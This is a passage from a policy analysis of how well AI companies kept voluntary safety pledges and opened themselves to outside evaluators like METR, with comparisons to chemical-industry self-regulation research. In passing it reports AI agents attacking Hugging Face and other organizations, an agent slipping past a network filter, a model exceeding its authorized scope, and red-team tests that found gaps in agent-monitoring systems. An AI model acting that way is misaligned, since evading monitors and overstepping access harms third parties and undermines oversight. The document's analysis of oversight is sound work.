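| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold tied to an example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Threshold tied to "historical rates" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
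| Updates to the safety argument for a model | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help to justify release |

Each change makes it harder to show that the company has broken its word. For example, an outsider could have tried to measure whether a model had doubled the pace of research compared with 2020–2024, although this would have been difficult. The term "historical rates" is much less clear.

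Google DeepMind and xAI did not clearly justify their changes, so readers can't tell which edits were corrections and which weakened the commitments. Some could be improvements. Perhaps the doubling figure was a bad guess, or the three councils no longer existed. Still, this is a fairly clear failure to do what the Seoul text asked. A list of changes with a sentence explaining each would have been enough.

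By mid-2026 the leading companies had moved to a different kind of pause pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. They would do so only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge. No company can break this pledge alone, so it doesn't restrain any of them today, though it might be useful as an opening offer in a negotiation.

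### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

This pledge looks unusually precise, and it should have become easier to keep. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. But in May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

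The sources in the Fortune report were anonymous. OpenAI could argue that it had until 2027 to deliver, and it could count other safety research towards the pledge. The pledge had a number but no yearly schedule, no public figure for the total and no outsider to measure either. The promised research also competed with OpenAI's products for chips, since a chip can't run a safety experiment and serve a customer at the same time. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably didn't keep the promise as most readers would have understood it.

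### A safety report after the release

Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a smaller matter. Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish safety reports on major new models, but it released this one on March 25, 2025, without a report. It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish the report when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and test results.

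The promise had no fixed deadline, so Google's interpretation was defensible. But that interpretation defeated much of the promise's purpose, because people were already using the model. Google published after a three-week delay, which is less serious than never publishing. Still, a company that can call a release "experimental" can decide when its obligation starts. An audit pledge triggered by a "release" would have the same weakness unless it defined the word.

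### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work or products, somewhat to their own disadvantage. These decisions complicate the skeptics' case because they show that companies don't always loosen their promises.

| Time | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | Its own tests, in which the model found and exploited unknown software flaws |
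| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training aimed at deployment, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent had slipped past a network filter during training |
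| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

The Future of Life Institute describes the Mythos case. Anthropic announced its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026). Press Trust of India reported the September pause. The Associated Press linked that pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

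Three of the five cases followed an incident, whichever account of the September pause is right, and the other two followed a worrying test result. No company in these cases stopped because it had reached a date set in an old pledge.

OpenAI's handling of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is the strongest case in which an earlier pledge may have changed a company's behavior. The company's framework had long included a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical classification. Two days later, it began a limited release and reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

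Here, a threshold that OpenAI had written in advance seems to have shaped what it did. But OpenAI made the August announcement less than three weeks after it discovered the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have applied the framework as strictly without that attack.

A framework can also make it practical for a company to pause, even when an incident prompts the decision. A company that has spent two years writing thresholds may have staff who run the right tests, know whom to tell and can request a pause through an existing procedure. This explanation is plausible and resembles the argument that an early audit pledge prepares a company. Testing it would require internal records of how the decisions were made, or a comparable developer that had an incident but no framework.

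Anthropic restricted Mythos shortly after it dropped its promise to pause, so it acted cautiously even without that pledge. This equally weakens the case that dropping the pledge made the company reckless and the case that pledges are what make companies careful.

These pauses also complicate the claim that a company can't stop alone. Both companies did, though their pauses lasted only weeks and mostly covered part of their work. The 2023 pledge could have required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models until it had developed adequate safeguards, which might have taken years.

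In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Because Anthropic was complying with an order, the suspension isn't evidence of whether companies keep voluntary pledges.

### Which pledges held

Companies mostly kept their promises to publish something by a set date, although some were late and a few never delivered. These pledges required staff time and some openness, but they didn't delay any products. Companies were worse at keeping promises that involved numbers. xAI dropped its demanding example limits before they could apply, Google DeepMind replaced its doubling figure with vaguer wording, and OpenAI's safety team reportedly never got the 20% it was promised.

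Promises to stop were the least durable. Four leading developers weakened theirs while competition was growing, by changing the text in advance rather than openly defying it. A simple count of broken pledges would leave out these changes and make the record look better than it is.

The pattern fits the simple model of careful and careless companies, in which a company keeps its pledge only while abandoning it would hurt the company more. It also fits a more charitable explanation, that companies made rash promises in 2023 and corrected them as they learned more. The two explanations lead to different predictions about mistaken promises that are easy to keep. If companies were mainly learning, they should have revised those about as often as the ones that are hard to keep, strengthening some promises and weakening others. Some frameworks did become more detailed, and Google DeepMind's now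 covers more kinds of risk. But all the documented changes to pledges about pausing at the four leading developers were in the same direction.

An audit pledge resembles the promises that companies kept as long as it only requires them to let in a few outsiders and publish a summary, but it becomes more like the promise to pause if a bad report could delay a major release.

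## Have promises of outside scrutiny led to outside scrutiny?

Outsiders can examine much more inside some AI companies today than they could in 2023. That access followed several promises, as well as serious incidents, government pressure and years of working with the same evaluators. The order of events can partly separate these possible causes.

### Testing before release

In June 2023, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, governments and AI companies agreed that both had a role in testing new models before and after release. The agreement wasn't binding and didn't specify how much time or access the testers would get.

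Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to run the tests. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release, although Google DeepMind had given it some early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

The Seoul commitments, made a month later, required even less. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all," they involved outsiders in assessing risks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that it involved none.

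More specific agreements worked better. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the US and UK institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes published their own reports and cautioned that they had had limited time. The report on Claude came out about four weeks after customers got the model.

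These agreements named a tester and specified when it would get access, which the Bletchley promise did not. But the institutes had also spent a year hiring people who could do the testing, so the better drafting doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The access also remained voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, a decision that caused concern inside the British government. Anthropic had worked with the institute before. The article appeared on September 10, 2026, two days before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company.

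Even reliable testing before release would miss some risks, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. METR made this argument in January 2025, and much of its later work has been about what companies do with their unreleased models.

### What METR could see before September 2026

METR has said that some of its early work with developers was confidential and done without the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its access then widened over about a year, before any company promised embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff.

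| Published | Company | What METR examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | A public evaluation with some details removed |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models, plus further answers from the company | METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Comments on the evidence and the redactions |
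| March 2026 | Anthropic | Some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, over three weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| After a February–March 2026 pilot | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning | A public report and a private one for each company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Its February report on the risks of automated AI research | METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion |

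The companies had considerable influence over what METR looked at. Anthropic wrote the risk reports, so it chose the claims METR started from, although METR could ask for more evidence. During the 2025 review, METR obtained some of this evidence in writing and some in conversation, and both organizations revised their documents as a result. In the pilot with four companies, METR itself laid out the process.

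METR could publish its conclusions without giving the companies editorial control, but each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of these terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no company's redactions in the pilot hid anything important to the conclusions, except where the report explicitly flags it.

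The removed material could be fairly minor. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the GPT-5 evaluation: details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

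The May 2026 review is the best evidence that METR could publish an unwelcome result, because it included criticism that an undemanding auditor would probably have left out. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

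Few other evaluators had such good access. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators often had limited time, information and access to models. They also noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

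Before September 2026, a few companies were letting one trusted nonprofit see more and more. This resembles the creeping commitment that Haack and colleagues described at the banks, but it is unclear which commitment was deepening. Anthropic had promised to publish risk reports, and inviting METR to review them made the reports more credible. But no pledge that covered all four companies in the pilot required them to share their best internal models.

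### Access after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, covering the questions to answer, the access they might need and how to share their findings. On August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI's discovery, METR published its own brief investigation. OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released reports the same day.

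METR's investigation covered the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, which an outsider could hardly study without records from OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among its risk assessments. METR takes no payment for these assessments, although AI companies have provided access and free use of their models.

Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul text promised outside investigations of incidents, so the attack explains this access much better than a pledge does. The attack also harmed another company, which made it much harder for OpenAI to handle privately. An incident that stayed inside OpenAI might never have led to an outside review.

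When a company grants access after a failure, outside investigators can explain what went wrong but are too late to prevent it, and the company can end their access when the investigation is over. A standing audit arrangement would let outsiders look for problems that no one outside the company has noticed yet.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei made his promise in an essay on September 12, 2026. Anthropic later summarized it as a commitment to "stronger independent, third-party assessment" of its models and safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Both were early commitments, made without a settled method.

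Six days later, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators "access comparable to an employee's" and says they will be able to follow models through training and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

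Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavorable report could therefore put both business relationships at risk. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

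Anthropic defended the payment as a temporary solution for urgent work and said pooled or government money should eventually replace it. This is a reasonable defense of paying someone, but it doesn't explain why the first partner had to be such a large customer.

METR has fewer financial ties. It relies mostly on donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies, though the companies give it large amounts of free model access, which it uses. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Evaluators who refuse fees can still have conflicts of interest, particularly in a small field where many of the experts know each other.

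On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

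Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the two sides agreed in advance on what categories of information could be redacted. The embedded team must not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

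Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts there with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the second tier can publish without approval but still face redactions. METR is on the third tier, which gives the most access. The organizations Anthropic calls "independent evaluators" therefore differ widely in how freely they can criticize it.

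OpenAI has announced less about its general terms. Its four agreements with outside organizations give them access according to the needs of each evaluation. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR posted the results on October 22. Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise at least seven months earlier, before either company made its September promise. OpenAI may also have agreed to its exercise before September, since three weeks of testing takes time to arrange and write up.

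### The November report and its redactions

On November 5, METR published a study of how fast AI was improving at Anthropic. The study shows that an outsider can learn a lot from this kind of access, though little of the evidence may reach the public.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

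Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

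METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions matter more than usual. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but only people with access can try. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would have increased the danger by helping other developers to speed up too. That may well be true, but a company could make the same argument about almost any evidence of rapid progress.

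A companion review produced a clearer disagreement. Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for AI that can automate research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible, though not certain, that they had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with private information publicly questioned whether a company had correctly applied its own policy, which is what an audit is supposed to make possible.

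These reports appeared eight weeks after the September pledge, but METR started work a month before the essay. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators in the pledge. He had little reason to play down the pledge's effect, so his account is fairly strong evidence that the pledge did not lead to the reports.

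No entry on METR's public list up to November 5 is described as the embedded team's work. As written, the new redaction terms look better than the right to remove any non-public information, but they have yet to be tested on findings that Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

### The accord's missing auditors

The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies than the embedded-evaluator pledges but commits them to less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises, with an outside assessor as one of four layers of controls and audits. The others include internal controls and an internal team that checks they work. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also lists board oversight.

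The accord lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, so a company that hires someone to test one model could claim to have kept its promise.

The accord gained some dates on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
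- By January 31, 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by January 31, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

These dates are an improvement, since people can now ask on January 1 who the auditors are. But the first deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no public deadline for an audit report. A board committee could review compliance on January 31, when the auditor has been in place for only a month and hasn't reported anything. If the committee finds a problem, the published milestones don't require the company to tell the public.

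By early December, no appointment made specifically under the accord had come to light, nor had any published contract or audit report, although companies may have signed contracts without announcing them. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, so it may count METR as its outside evaluator. However, METR doesn't take payment for its risk assessments, which fits poorly with a promise to "hire" an auditor. Accenture would fit the word better but has the customer relationship.

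Someone would also have to judge whether the chosen auditors are any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from a stricter accord, but the question is fair, because six companies could each hire an auditor with a different idea of what an audit is.

### How the September promises score

The table applies the nine-element checklist to the three September promises. An element scores one point if the company or the accord has publicly settled it and half a point if it is partly settled. The scores include terms made public by early December, so they are more generous than scores from the day the promises were made would be. A zero means no such term is public, though a private contract may contain one.

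| Element | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | OpenAI's matching pledge | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | ½: its most powerful models, with no full list | ½: set separately for each evaluation | 0: "model safety", with no list of models |
| Auditor and independence | ½: METR unpaid, but Accenture is a paid partner and a customer | ½: four named organizations, with few public rules on conflicts | 0: "independent", with no name or test |
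| Access | 1: close to that of internal risk staff, with stated exceptions | ½: varies with the evaluation | 0 |
| Criteria | ½: the company's own safety commitments | 0 | 0: companies still have to set their own minimum standards |
| Date or trigger | 0: work has begun, but no date for a report | 0 | ½: a date for hiring, none for results |
| Adverse findings | 1: METR can publish them without a veto | 0 | 0 |
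| Progress reports | 0: updates, but no promised schedule | 0 | ½: one announcement due by December 31 |
| Consequence of a lapse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 9** | **3½** | **1½** | **1** |

The half points are debatable, and a stricter scorer could remove several. Anthropic's score also reflects its terms with METR. If the table covered only SecureBio's current arrangement, Anthropic would lose the point for adverse findings because SecureBio needs approval to publish.

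A company that breaks any of the three promises faces no penalty except bad publicity. The companies also haven't specified who must agree to a change. For example, nothing Anthropic has announced would require an outsider's consent if it moved METR to a lower tier next year. Penalties and rules for approving changes are two of the easiest elements to settle early.

The weak scores on criteria are more understandable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science can't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

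Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring would catch an agent that tried to disable its own logging. Evaluators could then look for a way the agent could do this undetected. This gives them something definite to check, though the company could make only claims it can easily meet. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their results don't affect development decisions. None of the September promises requires a company to act on what the evaluators find.

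### What brought the evaluators in?

The Bletchley promise seems to have done little by itself. Governments got better access after the US agreements were signed and the institutes had staff ready to use it. But Anthropic could still turn AISI away in 2026, so having a capable government tester did not guarantee access either.

The earlier pledges may have helped METR indirectly. Developers that had published safety frameworks needed to show that they were following them, and an outside review was a good way to do so. This might explain the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but it explains less well why Google and Meta joined the pilot in early 2026. They may have trusted METR by then, or not wanted to be absent when Anthropic and OpenAI were taking part.

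Incidents have the clearest effect on outside scrutiny, since the review of the Hugging Face attack would not have existed without the attack. The September pledges followed a summer in which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems, and these break-ins probably influenced the pledges' timing. If so, the incidents may have led to the pledges, and the pledges to some of the evaluators' access, so the two are not entirely separate causes.

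The best evidence that the September pledge itself mattered is that Anthropic's terms became less restrictive afterwards. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. METR published its own list of conditions on October 14, including private interviews with staff and timely publication, and Anthropic announced terms without a veto the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR saying its report would openly describe the limits on its work.

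A company that has publicly promised independent evaluators can't easily insist on approving what they write. METR could have walked away, and everyone would have known which promise had been broken. Supporters of early pledges expect them to work this way. But the pledge probably had only a modest effect, because METR had already published a critical review in May without one. The pledge may have turned separate favors into a standing arrangement with narrower redactions.

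The effect of pledges is harder to judge at OpenAI. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, so one company's pledge may have prompted a competitor's. But OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face attack and had plenty of reason to invite outsiders in anyway. Its agreements also followed the White House accord, so the government may deserve some of the credit.

The government's influence is easier to see in the accord's deadlines. The accord had no public deadlines for two months, until the companies agreed to some when they met with officials in December. Still, the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so the companies have little reason to fear a penalty if they are late.

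There is no good evidence that customers demanded outside scrutiny. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its research, and future investors might value an outside opinion on the company's risks. That is a plausible motive for giving METR access, but there is no public evidence that it affected the decision.

The deadline at the end of December will be a better test. If several signatories name their auditors just before it, the timing will suggest that the accord made them act. Companies published their safety frameworks just before the Seoul deadline, which suggested the same about that pledge. If signatories name only evaluators they were already working with, the accord will have changed very little.

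## Do early pledges predict later conduct in other industries?

There are so few AI companies that it's hard to find a fair comparison for the ones that signed a pledge. Other industries have hundreds of both signers and non-signers. The chemical industry has the longest record. Climate targets most resemble a promise to be audited, because a company can register its intention first and work out the details later.

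### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The American chemical industry became much less popular in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered too. In October 1989, the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety promises, and required every member to adopt it.

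King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes how little the program demanded at first. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but none required a specific cut in pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" with a program to reduce office paper use. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one.

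King and Lenox could test the program because a federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions from 1987 onwards, whether or not their owners had joined. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated how clean each plant was for its kind:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, in that line of business, in that year

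The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. King and Lenox had expected heavy polluters to join because they have more to learn from other members and more need of a good reputation to point to after an accident.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for all lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that Responsible Care had made its members worse, but they were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

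The slow improvement has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The program may also have led companies that never joined to improve. From 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the program's effect.

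### Correcting for who joins

The gap between members and non-members could also be a selection effect. A simple comparison makes the program look worse than it is if the companies more likely to join are those that find it hard to cut pollution, and better than it is if they are those that were about to clean up anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that King and Lenox didn't solve this problem. King and Lenox's test that controlled for lasting differences could draw only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. It also used production figures that were often unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

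Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, a technique that requires something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. They used the company's other plants. Suppose local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. If many such plants become cleaner after joining, the program probably caused some of the improvement.

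This approach works only if a cleanup in New Jersey doesn't make a cleanup in Louisiana easier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't prove it.

They found no reduction in pollution per employee that they could attribute to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the program. In the version published in 2013, which covered more plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset about four years of reductions.

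In the raw figures, though, members improved faster. Between 1990 and 2000, their toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. But many of the dirtiest companies were members, and such companies usually improve fastest with or without a program.

The industry still publishes members' results without comparing them with those of nonmembers. For example, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. In 2002, Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

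### Adding outside auditors

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to Lenox that it had already replaced the old codes and introduced a security program with third-party verification. It was also about to require outside audits of its members' management systems. If weak checking was the main problem, these audits should have helped.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new rules, which required every member to let accredited, independent auditors inspect its headquarters and plants. The audits began in 2005, and each company had to complete its first by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. These rules were far stricter than anything AI companies have accepted so far.

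The researchers compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. For example, if members cut their emissions by 10 tons and non-members by 8, the researchers would attribute only 2 tons to the audits. This comparison removes the effect of any fixed differences between the two groups. In the final version, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) also used instrumental variables to account for differences in who joined.

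The audits had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. They may still have had an effect too small to detect, and the estimate in the 2013 draft was a small reduction that could easily have been due to chance.

One likely reason is that a company could earn a certificate by showing auditors that it had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress, even if it chose modest goals. Another is that auditors were often confirming that companies did what the law already required. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988.

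An AI company may not become safer just because an auditor confirms that it follows its own safety framework. Auditors did much the same job in the chemical industry, and emissions didn't noticeably change.

### ISO 14001

Responsible Care copied its audits from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Both certify that a company has a management system without setting a limit on pollution, but the evidence for ISO 14001 is better.

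Vidovic and colleagues reviewed that evidence in their 2013 draft. They considered the studies by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel the most systematic. These two studies used different methods to compare certified plants with uncertified ones, and both found that the certified plants reduced their emissions more. However, a 2005 study by King and colleagues found no correlation between certification and lower emissions. Some of the earlier, more favorable studies were weak. One included no uncertified companies, and two others asked managers to rate the results of a certificate they had probably chosen themselves.

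Differences in who was audited may explain why nearly the same audit worked in one program and not in the other. Plants usually adopt ISO 14001 by choice, so those that apply may be the ones whose managers already want to improve. The studies tried to correct for this, but may not have done so fully. Responsible Care imposed its audits on every member at once, including those that didn't want them, so it is a better test of what an audit does to a reluctant company. The White House accord is similar in this respect, since all six signatories are supposed to hire an auditor whether or not they would have done so alone.

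### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care looks better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. The program did not yet have outside auditors.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 69% estimate comes from instrumental variables. When the researchers instead matched each member with a non-member that had similar observed characteristics, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Still, members did better under both methods, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

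It isn't obvious why the same program would prevent accidents but not pollution. Perhaps this is because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, whereas slow pollution mostly harms other people, few of whom notice. If so, companies would have put more effort into the promises that also protected them.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect of outside audits on how often members had accidents or how severe the accidents were.

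| Study | Companies or plants | Years | How it handles selection | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 companies | 1987–1996 | Controls for size and type; removes lasting differences in a second test | Slower improvement, or no difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, first version | 2,735 plants, 1,523 companies | 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase |
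| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1,867 companies | 1988–2001 | Instrumental variables; matching | Fewer accidents |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants | 1996–2010 | Before and after audits, against non-members; instrumental variables | No clear effect of audits on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 566 companies | 1996–2010 | Before and after audits, against non-members | No clear effect of audits on accidents |

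All five studies cover one program in one country, and several of them share researchers and data. They shouldn't count as five independent results.

### Companies that promised to police themselves

Some companies follow through on promises like these. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) looked for the conditions that make this more likely. They studied US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding their own violations and reporting them to the government.

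Sites were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. The same was true if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor history of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, in strategy+business, summarizes an earlier paper by the same researchers that reached a similar conclusion about past records.

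The finding about surveillance comes mainly from comparing sites that had all made the commitment, so it depends less on which sites chose to commit. But regulators don't inspect sites at random. They may have focused on large, prominent sites, which could have had other reasons to keep their word.

Surveillance helped while threats didn't, possibly because a site under threat will sign whatever makes the threat go away. If the same is true of AI companies, outsiders should be more skeptical of a pledge that a company makes in the middle of a scandal, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI has since given outside evaluators more access, so the timing of a pledge isn't enough to show whether a company will follow through.

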